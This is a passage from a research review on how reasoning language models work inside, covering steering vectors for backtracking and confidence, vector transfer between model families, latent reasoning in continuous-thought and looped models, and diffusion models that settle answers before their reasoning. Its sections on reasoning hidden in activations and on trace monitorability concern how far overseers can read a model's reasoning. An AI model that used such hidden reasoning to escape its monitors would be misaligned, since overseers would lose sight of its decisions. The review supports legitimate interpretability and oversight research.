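| Shared behaviours | Sort each model's sentences into types and compare the lists | Traces from different models contain similar kinds of step |
| Transferable vector | Convert one model's vector into another model's activations and use it there | The two models have corresponding directions with a similar effect |

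A transferable vector is the only direct evidence that something found in one model works in another, but it is also the least supported result.

### Making a vector for backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, made vectors for several behaviours in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their method has five steps:

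1. The model writes traces for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labels the passages in which the model backtracks, expresses uncertainty, tests an example or adds outside knowledge.
2. At each layer, the researchers average the activations over all passages with a given label. They include the token just before each passage, where the model may be about to change course.
3. They subtract the average over all the traces, which leaves a candidate vector for that layer.
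4. They estimate how much each layer's vector would change the model's next-token predictions and keep the most influential one. They ignore early layers, where the vectors mostly reflect particular words.
5. While the model writes a new trace, they add the vector at the chosen layer to get more of the behaviour, or subtract it to get less.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If activations average (3, 1) over backtracking passages and (1, 1) over all passages, the vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it to an activation of (0.5, 2) gives (2.5, 2), which is closer to the backtracking average.

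On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased backtracking, uncertainty and example testing in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion. Subtracting them reduced these behaviours. Venhoff and colleagues describe this as consistent control across architectures, but all three models are standard transformers that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The study measured how often a behaviour occurred but did not test whether it helped the model solve the task.

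The same method worked in both model families, but the best layer for backtracking was at a different relative depth, even though the models shared a teacher. It was layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model (38% of the way through), 17 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and 29 of 48 in the larger one (both about 60%).

### The recipe works without a shared teacher

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, used a similar method in three model families, with a sparse autoencoder for each model. They compared features under two prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning, and picked features that differed between the prompts and improved accuracy when made more active. They then gave the model the answer-only prompt and strengthened the chosen features only at the first generated token.

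| Model | GSM8K, answer only | Answer-only prompt with stronger features | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

Each family therefore has features that can start a trace. These features need not carry out the steps that follow, so the result is compatible with Ma and colleagues finding no features that respond to reasoning itself. The gains depended on the task. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, strengthening the features lowered accuracy in four of the six models. The step-by-step prompt lowered it in all six, probably in part because a length limit cut off many traces. The Qwen3 traces, for example, averaged about 510 tokens with very little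 variation.

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of behaviour within long traces. It covers three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. About 87% of their traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed an answer about eight times on average before they stopped.

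The study made two directions for each model. For the confidence direction, the researchers interrupted the trace after a proposed answer and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. For the commitment direction, they compared the last proposed answer in a trace with earlier ones. The table shows the difference between pushing the model one way and the other along each direction:

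| Model | Chance of a backtracking word next: confidence direction | Commitment direction | Confidence rating: confidence direction | Commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Distilled Qwen | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence and commitment directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.028. In all three models, the confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction did, but the commitment direction had little effect on the confidence rating. This one-way relationship appeared in both Olmo and Qwen. It is more specific than the finding that backtracking can be steered, so it is better evidence that the two model families have something in common.

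The effect also lasted beyond the next word. When steering continued after a proposed answer in the middle of a trace, increasing confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average, and decreasing confidence lengthened it by 2,511. Gentle steering from the start shortened traces by 8 to 20%, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On AIME problems, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because it became confident too early.

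Without steering, activations further along the confidence direction were correlated with a final answer in Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 (0.49 and 0.64), but not in the distilled model (0.00). Cheng and colleagues note that the training of Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 included reinforcement learning, and suggest testing whether it strengthens this link. The comparison includes only one distilled model, so it can suggest this explanation but not establish it. The distilled model's result does show that a direction can control a behaviour in a model without predicting when the model stops on its own.

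### A direction that the base model does not act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in the distilled Llama-8B model. They ran the same traces through this model and through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was trained from. They then made one vector for each model from its layer 10 activations at 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking passage, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

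The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already had a direction that training later connected to backtracking. This direction might represent something like doubt about the current approach, although the study does not identify what it represents.

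The vector worked better than vectors for other reasoning behaviours, and it did more than raise the probability of words such as "wait". It was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and some backtracking occurred without it, so Ward and colleagues treat it as one of several contributing signals. They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they could have missed backtracking that a base model expressed with different words. They tested only one pair of models.

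The vector is transferable only in a limited sense, because one model was trained from the other. They therefore have the same coordinates, and the vector needed no conversion. But the result matters for comparisons between families because it shows that two models can have nearly the same direction and respond to it differently. If a backtracking vector from Llama did not induce backtracking in Gemma, Gemma might still represent the same thing.

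### Sorting sentences into behaviours

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the behaviours themselves. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a sparse autoencoder to find them. They collected about 430,000 sentences from traces on 12,102 questions and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features, of which three could be active for any sentence, so each feature had to cover a broad type of sentence. Finally, they used a language model to name and describe each type from examples.

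The researchers did this for nine reasoning models. Four were Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models trained by reinforcement learning, four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, was trained on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. The final taxonomies had 5 to 15 categories each. For ORZ-7B, five autoencoders with different random seeds found largely the same categories, and 93% of features matched between runs.

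For all nine models, the three categories that the researchers later used most include some form of calculation, which is unsurprising because they counted uses on mathematics problems. Categories labelled "metacognitive", which presumably include remarks such as "let me check", are among the top three for two distilled models and QwQ, but for none of the ORZ models. The traces therefore share some behaviours, while others may depend on training.

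Similar category names are weak evidence of shared reasoning behaviours, however. When a person independently labelled ORZ-7B's 15 categories, eight labels matched the language model's and six partly matched. The person tended to describe the subject of the sentences, as in "Calculate physical properties", where the language model had written "Applying Known Formulas". One of ORZ-0.5B's categories is "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which is closer to a topic than to a way of reasoning.

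### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues then tested whether the base models could already perform these behaviours. They call their method constructive model diffing because it tries to construct the difference between two models instead of only describing it.

To make a category vector for each behaviour, they first fed the reasoning model's traces to the base model and marked every token that the base model would not have predicted. The autoencoder assigned each of these positions to a category. Training then adjusted that category's vector so that adding it to the base model's activations made the reasoning model's token more likely. A small network learned how strongly to apply the vector.

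The vectors went into a hybrid of the two models, which writes one token at a time:

1. Both models predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the most active category.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

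recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, ORZ-32B 97.2% and their hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. Averaged over GSM8K and two other sets of mathematics problems, the results were:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | RL | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RL | 81% |
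| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Distilled | −2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distilled | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | Distilled | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distilled | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 20% |

The RL-trained models average 76%. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, which matches the average if QwQ is included. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

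Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation gives it new ones from the teacher model. If so, the training method affects how far an explanation generalises. An explanation of how a base model checks a calculation might still hold after reinforcement learning, because the model would check it with the same mechanism, but it might not hold after distillation. An explanation that holds for two students of the same teacher could also fail for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

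### Training method or model family?

All four RL-trained models and three of the four distilled ones are based on Qwen2.5, so model family cannot explain most of the difference in recovery. The three 32B models are the cleanest comparison because they share a base model and have similar final accuracy. Recovery was 68% for ORZ and 20% for the other two.

The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is less well controlled. The distilled model started from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 and scored 93.4% on MATH-500, against 58.6% for the ORZ model, so its hybrid had to reach a much higher score.

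The Llama pair provides little evidence about the effect of model family. Its hybrid recovered nothing, but neither did the hybrid from the smallest distilled Qwen pair, and no Llama model in the study was trained by reinforcement learning. The 76% comes from one family and one training project. It is a separate question whether a Llama or Gemma base model already has the behaviours that reinforcement learning would bring out. The distilled models also share one teacher, so their low figure might not hold for a teacher whose style is closer to the student's.

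Low recovery could also mean, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that the method failed to find good vectors for the distilled models. The distilled models disagreed with their base models on 12 to 24% of tokens, compared with 5 to 12% for the RL-trained pairs. This is consistent with distillation changing a model more than RL does, but many of the differences may be in style rather than reasoning.

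### How much help the base model gets

The hybrid runs the full reasoning model alongside the base model, which weakens the claim in the paper's title. Suppose the base model is about to write "17 × 6 = 112" and the reasoning model would write 102. The mismatch would signal a possible error there, and the calculation vector might then lead the base model to write 102. The base model would have produced the right product, but only after its output had, in effect, been checked against the reasoning model's.

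A few vectors applied to a few tokens could in principle carry enough information to determine answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue otherwise. Choosing among 15 categories can convey almost four bits, so 20 such choices could convey nearly 80, while an answer between 0 and 999 needs only about ten. Nothing suggests that the categories encode answers in this way, but the small number of interventions does not rule it out.

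Their control experiments are more convincing. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B:

| Change to the hybrid | ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B |
|---|---|
| Random category at each disagreement | 20 to 28% |
| Random directions in place of the learned vectors | −28% and −13% |
| Learned vectors at random positions | −8% and 28% |

The hybrid therefore needs the learned vectors, and mostly needs the right category. Disturbing the base model wherever the two models disagree is not enough. All of these controls included the reasoning model, so they do not show how much of the success depends on it detecting mistakes. Replacing it with a small classifier that takes only the base model's activations as input could test this.

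The help is less of a problem for comparing training methods, because the distilled hybrids got the same kind of help, at more positions, and still recovered much less. So the evidence that these RL-trained and distilled models differ is stronger than the evidence that base models already know how to reason.

### Representations that improve during a trace

Steering can also change how a model represents the elements of a problem, rather than its behaviour. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* studies QwQ-32B on block-stacking puzzles with misleading action names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. As the model reasoned, its activations came to depend less on these names. To test whether this change helps, the researchers took activations from later in successful traces and mixed them into the activations for the same actions between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of new traces.

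The best-supported improvement was only 1.4 percentage points, at layer 40, from activations averaged over different sets of names (p = 0.021). That p-value is modest evidence because the study tested several layers. With some names the gain was much larger, up to 11 points at the best layer. Swapping vectors between actions also raised accuracy from about layer 30 onwards, which suggests that some of the benefit in later layers did not depend on the meaning of a particular action.

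The researchers found the change in representations in models from other lines, but did not test its effect in them. This matters because convergence is not enough to solve the puzzle. The distilled Qwen model's representations also converged, but it solved only 8% of the puzzles with one set of misleading names, compared with 35% for QwQ. QwQ's base model showed a similar change when it read QwQ's traces, so convergence seems to be a common response to a long text about the puzzle.

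### Moving a vector from one model to another

Since Llama's and Gemma's activations have different coordinates, researchers have to convert a vector from one before they can add it to the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) describes the usual approach. Both models process the same ordinary text, and a regression finds the matrix M and offset b that best predict model B's activations from model A's:

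h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

A steering vector v from model A becomes Mv in model B, where M is the regression's matrix. The regression's offset cancels because a steering vector is the difference between two activations. Suppose each activation has two numbers in A and three in B, and raising A's first number by 1 raises B's predicted second number by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The vector (1, 0) in A then becomes (0, 1, 0) in B. The regression was not fitted to examples of the behaviour, so the converted vector can work only if the directions that encode the behaviour in the two models also correspond on ordinary text. Even if the vector has the expected effect in B, this does not show that the two representations are identical.

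Researchers have used such maps for behaviours unrelated to reasoning. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a response and moved them between two sizes of Gemma 2. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes using a small model's vectors to steer a larger one. One of the few successes between families is Jiralerspong and Bricken's flattery vector, which worked in Qwen after they translated it from Llama.

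The most direct evidence for reasoning comes from Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*. They subtracted a model's activations under an answer-only prompt from those under a step-by-step prompt. They then converted the difference with a map restricted to the main directions of variation in each model, and added it to the target model under the answer-only prompt. On GSM8K, the results included:

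| Transfer | Target, answer only | With the transferred vector | Target with a step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 14B to 7B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen1.5, 7B to 14B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 7B | 10.0% | 63.4% | 53.8% |
| OLMo 2, 13B to 7B | 10.0% | 36.1% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9B to 2B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |

The transferred vector acts much like a prompt. It helps a model that can already reason in steps but hardly helps Gemma 2 2B, which also gains little from a step-by-step prompt. The vector therefore seems to carry an instruction to write out the steps, which the target model must already be able to do.

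A second experiment transferred a vector representing the difference between a base model and its post-trained version, both given a step-by-step prompt. On AGIEval Math, a set of exam problems, the vector from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. But a vector made with the same data and transferred from 14B to 4B lowered the score from 52.3% to 49.5%.

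The conversion was also sensitive to the number of directions in the map. For the step-by-step vectors, the best number ranged from 1 to 1,024, depending on the models and the benchmark. When the map used too many directions, the vector sometimes made the model reason in Chinese. Balasubramanian and colleagues take the lack of a single best number as a sign that the models' representations are not well aligned.

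All of these figures are for two sizes of model within one family. The study also reports consistent gains from moving the step-by-step vector between families, but describes those experiments as preliminary. These early results, for a vector that makes models write steps, are the only direct evidence that a reasoning vector works across families. None of the studies of backtracking or confidence moved a vector between families.

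This test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could take the confidence vector from Olmo 3, fit a map from Olmo 3 to Qwen 3 on ordinary text, and add the converted vector to Qwen 3 after a proposed answer. They would need to compare its effect with the effects of Qwen 3's own confidence vector, a converted vector for some other behaviour and a random vector of the same length. The random vector matters because Ward and colleagues found that even random noise noticeably increased how often their model wrote "wait".

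## Models that do part of their reasoning outside the text

The models compared so far write out their reasoning, though the text may omit some of it. Some newer designs carry out several steps in their activations before writing anything, which is called latent reasoning. Researchers can't give these unwritten steps to a second model or ask a judge to read them, so they have to explain the reasoning by examining the network's internals.

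### A vector in place of a word

Coconut and CODI, two ways of training continuous-thought models, skip the conversion of the final activation vector into a token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, describe the steps:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the latent reasoning.
2. It computes its final-layer vector as usual but does not pick a token.
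3. The vector itself becomes the next input. CODI first passes it through a small extra network.
4. The model repeats this a fixed number of times, usually six in these experiments.
5. A closing marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

Both methods learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes every step, then gradually replaces the steps with vectors. CODI trains one network to answer both with and without written steps, and pushes the network's activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

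### The same layers again

A looped transformer does its extra work before each token. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, use a simple version:

x⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + τₜ), for t = 1, …, T.

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the input text as vectors, f is a block of layers that uses the same weights in every iteration, and τₜ is a learned vector that marks the iteration. The model picks a token only after iteration T. With T = 2, the first iteration could compute 102 and the second could add 5.

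| Design | What the reader sees for 17 × 6 + 5 | Where 102 might be |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with a trace | "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 = 107" | In the text |
| Continuous thought | "107" | In a vector that the model feeds back |
| Looped transformer without a trace | "107" | In the activations between two iterations |

A standard model can also answer such a short sum directly, but these designs allow longer hidden calculations. A looped model can still write a trace, though theorists have proved that its loops can replace some of the written steps. If the answer is 117, a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model multiplied wrongly, added wrongly or followed the teacher's hint. A vector might also represent more than one value, giving some weight to both 102 and 112.

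### Reading the steps from the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with both methods. They used arithmetic word problems and two logic tasks, which ask whether something belongs to a category, given a chain of "is a" statements. On the logic tasks, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the latent steps. Models that wrote their reasoning needed 47 to 98% of their steps there. The apparent advantage of latent reasoning over answering directly almost disappeared when the models being compared had the same training data.

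The models did need their vectors for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into its ten most likely tokens, then checked whether the numbers in a known solution appeared among them in the right order. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens included 30, then 40 and finally 70, the right answer.

This search found a complete solution behind 93% of correct answers from the Coconut-trained GPT-2 model and 65–71% of those from the other three models. It could take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. When it used only the vectors, the rates fell to 65% for that model and 8–17% for the others, so most of the models encoded results such as 102 but not the 17 and 6 that went into them. The search rarely succeeded by chance. When the researchers looked for solutions to five unrelated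 problems, they found at least one only 2–8% of the time.

They also tested for steps without using a known solution. If a vector seems to contain 102 because the model computed 17 × 6, changing the 6 in the question to 7 should change the decoded number to 119. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could build a full chain of steps behind 67% of correct answers when they required all three such changes to work for every step, and behind 93% when they required only one. With Llama, the share fell by up to 49 percentage points. The same training method can therefore produce less readable vectors in another model. However, the Llama version solved only 35.7% of arithmetic problems, compared with the 45.3% that CODI's developers had reported for Coconut on the same model, so it may simply have learned the method less well.

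This test changes the question, not the vectors, so it does not show that the answer depends on the decoded step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational.

### Changing the vectors

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, did change the vectors. They trained a three-layer transformer with CODI to multiply a number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 4, 6 and 3, the intermediate value is 4 × 6 + 1 = 25. The next step gives 25 × 3 + 1 = 76, so the answer is 26.

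The intermediate value was readable in all six vectors. To see which vectors the answer depended on, Liang and Pan replaced the second input with a wrong number, then restored activations from the correct run at one position at a time. Restoring them at the opening marker could recover every answer. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but the later ones recovered none, even though they also contained the value in a normal run. The final input went almost directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate value.

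With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Giving the model up to 20 vectors did not reliably produce a longer chain. When the researchers changed the divisor from 50 to 41, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value disappeared.

Their explanation is that some calculations erase information. Multiplying 3, 8 or 13 by 10 and then dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 30 in each case, so the model no longer needs the original number. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 59% share a factor with 50 and have this effect. When the divisor is 41, which is prime, no smaller multiplier has this effect, so the model would have to keep track of the whole chain. A correct answer on the easier version is therefore weak evidence that the model worked through every step.

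### Readable steps in models without the feedback

Even when intermediate values are readable, the feedback may have nothing to do with them. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested this with a version of GPT-2 that had the same training stages as Coconut but received fixed, learned tokens in place of its own vectors. They also trained a Coconut model with its training stages partly mixed up. They then removed the latent steps from all the models:

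| Model | Graph task | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, stages mixed up | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The graph task is one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's logic tasks. Earlier researchers had suggested that Coconut solves it by searching many paths at once, because its vectors gave increasing weight to the right path. The model without feedback showed the same pattern. In arithmetic, the extra positions in the model without feedback contained correct intermediate values more often than CODI's vectors did. These values may still come from a real calculation, since the model can compute at the extra positions while it reads the question. But it lost only 5 points without those positions, while Coconut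 lost 28, so the readability of the steps is a poor guide to how much a model relies on them.

Aswal and colleagues also patched vectors from one question into a run on another, and measured how much of the original output returned:

recovery = 1 − (distance after patching / distance before patching).

Recovery is the fraction by which patching reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output, so a reduction from 4 to 1 is a recovery of 0.75. In arithmetic, replacing all the latent vectors of Coconut or CODI together restored more of the output than any other change, but on the graph task it restored almost nothing.

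The graph vectors can still influence Coconut's answers, even if the model doesn't need them. When Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive, its answers changed much more often than when they amplified random directions. The Coconut model with mixed-up stages even did better at arithmetic without its vectors.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports more positive results. In its tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, a simple linear map could reconstruct written steps from the vectors with high fidelity, and the vectors could steer the model. This suggests that the steps are readable in larger models too. But a trained map, like a probe, can recover information that the model does not use.

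### Following a path through a loop

Looped transformers are the clearest case of a model using hidden steps. Sesodia and colleagues gave small models a cycle of 16 numbered nodes, with its links in random order, and asked which node comes a certain number of steps after a starting node. If the path from node 3 goes to 11, 6, 2 and then 9, for example, the node four steps after 3 is 9. They compared a four-layer block that runs eight times with an ordinary transformer of 32 separate layers.

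In the looped model, probes found the next node on the path about once per iteration. The ordinary model learned the task only with a lower learning rate or extra training signals in its middle layers. With the lower rate, probes found only the starting node in the first 25 layers, and then all four nodes on a four-step path became readable between layers 26 and 30. The two networks had the same depth and gave the same answers, but an explanation of when one takes each step would be wrong for the other.

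The looped model also used these steps. The researchers replaced its activations partway through a run with those from a run on the same cycle with a different starting node. Two of three trained models always completed the new path when the swap came after the second iteration or later, and the third did from the sixth iteration. Swapping in activations from a different cycle worked less reliably, and produced the expected combination of the two paths in only one of five models.

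The model that Sesodia and colleagues checked went forwards around a cycle of 16, even when it could have taken four steps backwards instead of 12 forwards. Other models did not take one step per iteration. Those with only four iterations took several steps in each, and one with 16 iterations reached the right answer although most of the nodes on its path never became readable.

Looped transformers also differ from one another. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) compares two designs on tasks that apply a series of operations, such as following relations in a knowledge graph. One design adds the question back in at every iteration and keeps the current result at the answer position. The other reads the question only once and passes results from each position to the next. The designs also differ in other ways, so it is unclear which difference caused them to handle results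 differently.

In the second design, a result could remain readable after the model had lost the ability to use it. After further iterations, the logit lens still identified one intermediate result with 96.9% accuracy, but the probability of the correct next result had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction to the activations raised that probability to 0.698. Only this intervention showed that the model could no longer build on the correctly decoded result.

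Like the CODI model, both designs could also find correct answers in the remainder task with 50 without clearly representing the early steps. An explanation based on what the task allows a model to discard may therefore generalise better than one based on where a network stores its results. All three models were small, and the two studies come largely from the same researchers.

### What happens to the tools

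Most tools that intervene in a network still work, while those that depend on text often have nothing to examine:

| Tool | In a continuous-thought or looped model without a trace |
|---|---|
| Planting a hint | The answer can still change, but a judge has no trace to read |
| Giving a trace to another model | There is no text to give, and the other model would need a way to convert the vectors |
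| Cutting the reasoning short | Works with an early closing marker or fewer iterations |
| Probes and patching | Work at each vector or iteration |
| Logit lens | Found many arithmetic steps in Coconut and CODI, but followed every step in only one of Sesodia and colleagues' models for each number of iterations |
| Training-data attribution | Works, but combines all iterations unless researchers change it |

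If a continuous-thought model writes only its answer, researchers have no written trace to compare with its activations. Any intermediate step, such as "17 × 6 = 102", is the researchers' own reading of those activations. They can check whether that reading is accurate, but there is no written explanation from the model to test for faithfulness.

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) adapts TracIn, a method that estimates how much a training example z helped or hurt the model on a test question z′. TracIn compares the gradients of the loss on z and z′, meaning the changes to the weights that would increase each loss. A positive score means training on z also reduced the loss on z′.

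A looped model uses the same weights in every iteration, so its gradient is a sum with one part, φₜ, for each iteration t. The adapted method scores these parts separately:

Iₜ(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ; z) · φₜ(wₖ; z′).

Here wₖ are the weights at the k-th saved point in training, ηₖ is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. Summing Iₜ over all iterations gives the ordinary TracIn score for the looped weights. If an example scores +3 in an early iteration and −3 in a late one, TracIn gives 0, while the new method shows both effects.

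Kaissis and colleagues first used the method on a small model that determines whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. On an alternating string, the influence of training data rose and fell every four iterations, so they looked at the activations and found a cycle of four states. A lookup table based on these states predicted the right answer for about 93% of random 40-digit strings. The attribution scores trace the influence of training data, not the content of a calculation, so they could not have shown on their own what the states did.

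### From small tasks to general language models

The neat sequences of steps come from small models that learned one kind of problem. Sesodia and colleagues, whose largest model has about 26 million parameters, don't claim that the same pattern would form in models trained on general text. Their task has a known correct node at every step, and they trained their models on paths of every length.

Sesodia and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study that found little evidence of one step per iteration in Huginn-3.5B, a general-purpose looped model. That study may have missed steps, because it used no probes and relied on readouts similar to the logit lens, which missed steps in some of the small models. Training may also matter, because Huginn was trained with a varying number of iterations.

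Kaissis and colleagues also examined a looped chat model with 328 million parameters. On GSM8K problems, its accuracy stopped improving after four iterations, the average number used in its training. The last iteration alone usually accounted for at least half of the training data's influence, whether the model ran two iterations or 16. This could mean that the model tracks how close it is to the end, as the researchers suggest, but they did not look for intermediate results such as 102.

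### Diffusion models write out of order

Diffusion language models produce text, but not from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a fixed number of blank positions, predicts all of them at once, keeps its most confident predictions and repeats the process for the rest. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that the intermediate outputs should usually be readable, because training makes them imitate natural language. But the model may fill in the answer before the reasoning, even when the answer comes last in the text.

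*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) recorded when each token became permanent in three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper calls a response answer-first if the answer became permanent before the median token of the reasoning that precedes it in the text. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5%.

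The amount of space for the response also had a large effect on whether the reasoning came before the answer. On MATH-500, the two LLaDA models filled in 77 to 84% of their reasoning after the answer when they had 256 or 512 positions, but only 2% and 6% when they had 1,024. Dream-7B, which its developers adapted from a left-to-right model, never exceeded 2%. A finding about the order of reasoning may therefore not generalise even among diffusion models.

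To test whether the order matters, Yeom and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions with a reserved position for the answer. For the first half of the process, they blocked either that position or a reasoning token that normally became permanent at about the same time. Blocking the answer gave higher accuracy than blocking the reasoning token in LLaDA-8B (90.0% against 87.5%), LLaDA-1.5 (90.6% against 88.4%) and Dream (69.7% against 55.8%). Waiting for more of the reasoning therefore seems to improve the answer, although reserving a position made the models settle on an answer much earlier than they do in ordinary responses.

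A model can also settle on its answer after much of its reasoning, even when the answer comes first on the page. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to print the answer before the reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 67% in relative terms for Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, but by no more than 14% for LLaDA, which doesn't. LLaDA's answers to simple additions became permanent at around step 10 of 256. Its answers to the hardest formulas became permanent at around step 203, after much of the reasoning, but it still got only one of them right.

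*Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) also found that these models often produce a wrong answer first and then a justification for it. Cutting off the printed text after each sentence is therefore a poor test of whether the reasoning came first. A record of when tokens become permanent is a better test, but it doesn't capture computation at positions that are still blank. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that these positions have activations, which other positions can use as hidden intermediate steps.

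### State-space and hybrid models

There is very little evidence about the written reasoning of state-space models. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained a Mamba model and a transformer of similar size on an artificial comparison task, with and without written steps. Mamba scored perfectly on familiar kinds of examples but near zero on unfamiliar ones, even with written steps, while the transformer generalised. These results show what the models learned, but not whether Mamba's answers depended on the steps it wrote.

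Researchers have also adapted tools for attribution and for editing stored facts to Mamba, in work cited by *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026). That paper reports that causal tests do not identify a single location for the mechanism it studies in Mamba-2. Méloux and colleagues similarly found competing explanations in tiny networks. The 2026 paper does not cover written reasoning.

Hybrid models, which combine state-space layers with attention, would be easier to compare with the transformers in earlier studies. *CLASP* (2026) describes the Nemotron-3 hybrids as among the best models at multi-step reasoning. Researchers could run planted-hint tests on such models with existing tools. Two of the hint studies may already have tested a related design, since they included Qwen3.5-27B, and the smaller Qwen3.5-2B uses mostly linear attention. Neither study separated the effect of architecture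 from that of training. Doing so would require a hybrid and a standard transformer trained on the same data and tested with the same hints and the same cuts to their reasoning traces.

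## What developers measure in their production models

Developers can read the full traces of their closed models and can train versions of a model that differ in only one respect. They could therefore compare two architectures trained on the same data, which the research on hybrid models has not done. Their published work on traces mostly concerns monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its trace.

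### How a monitor's success becomes a score

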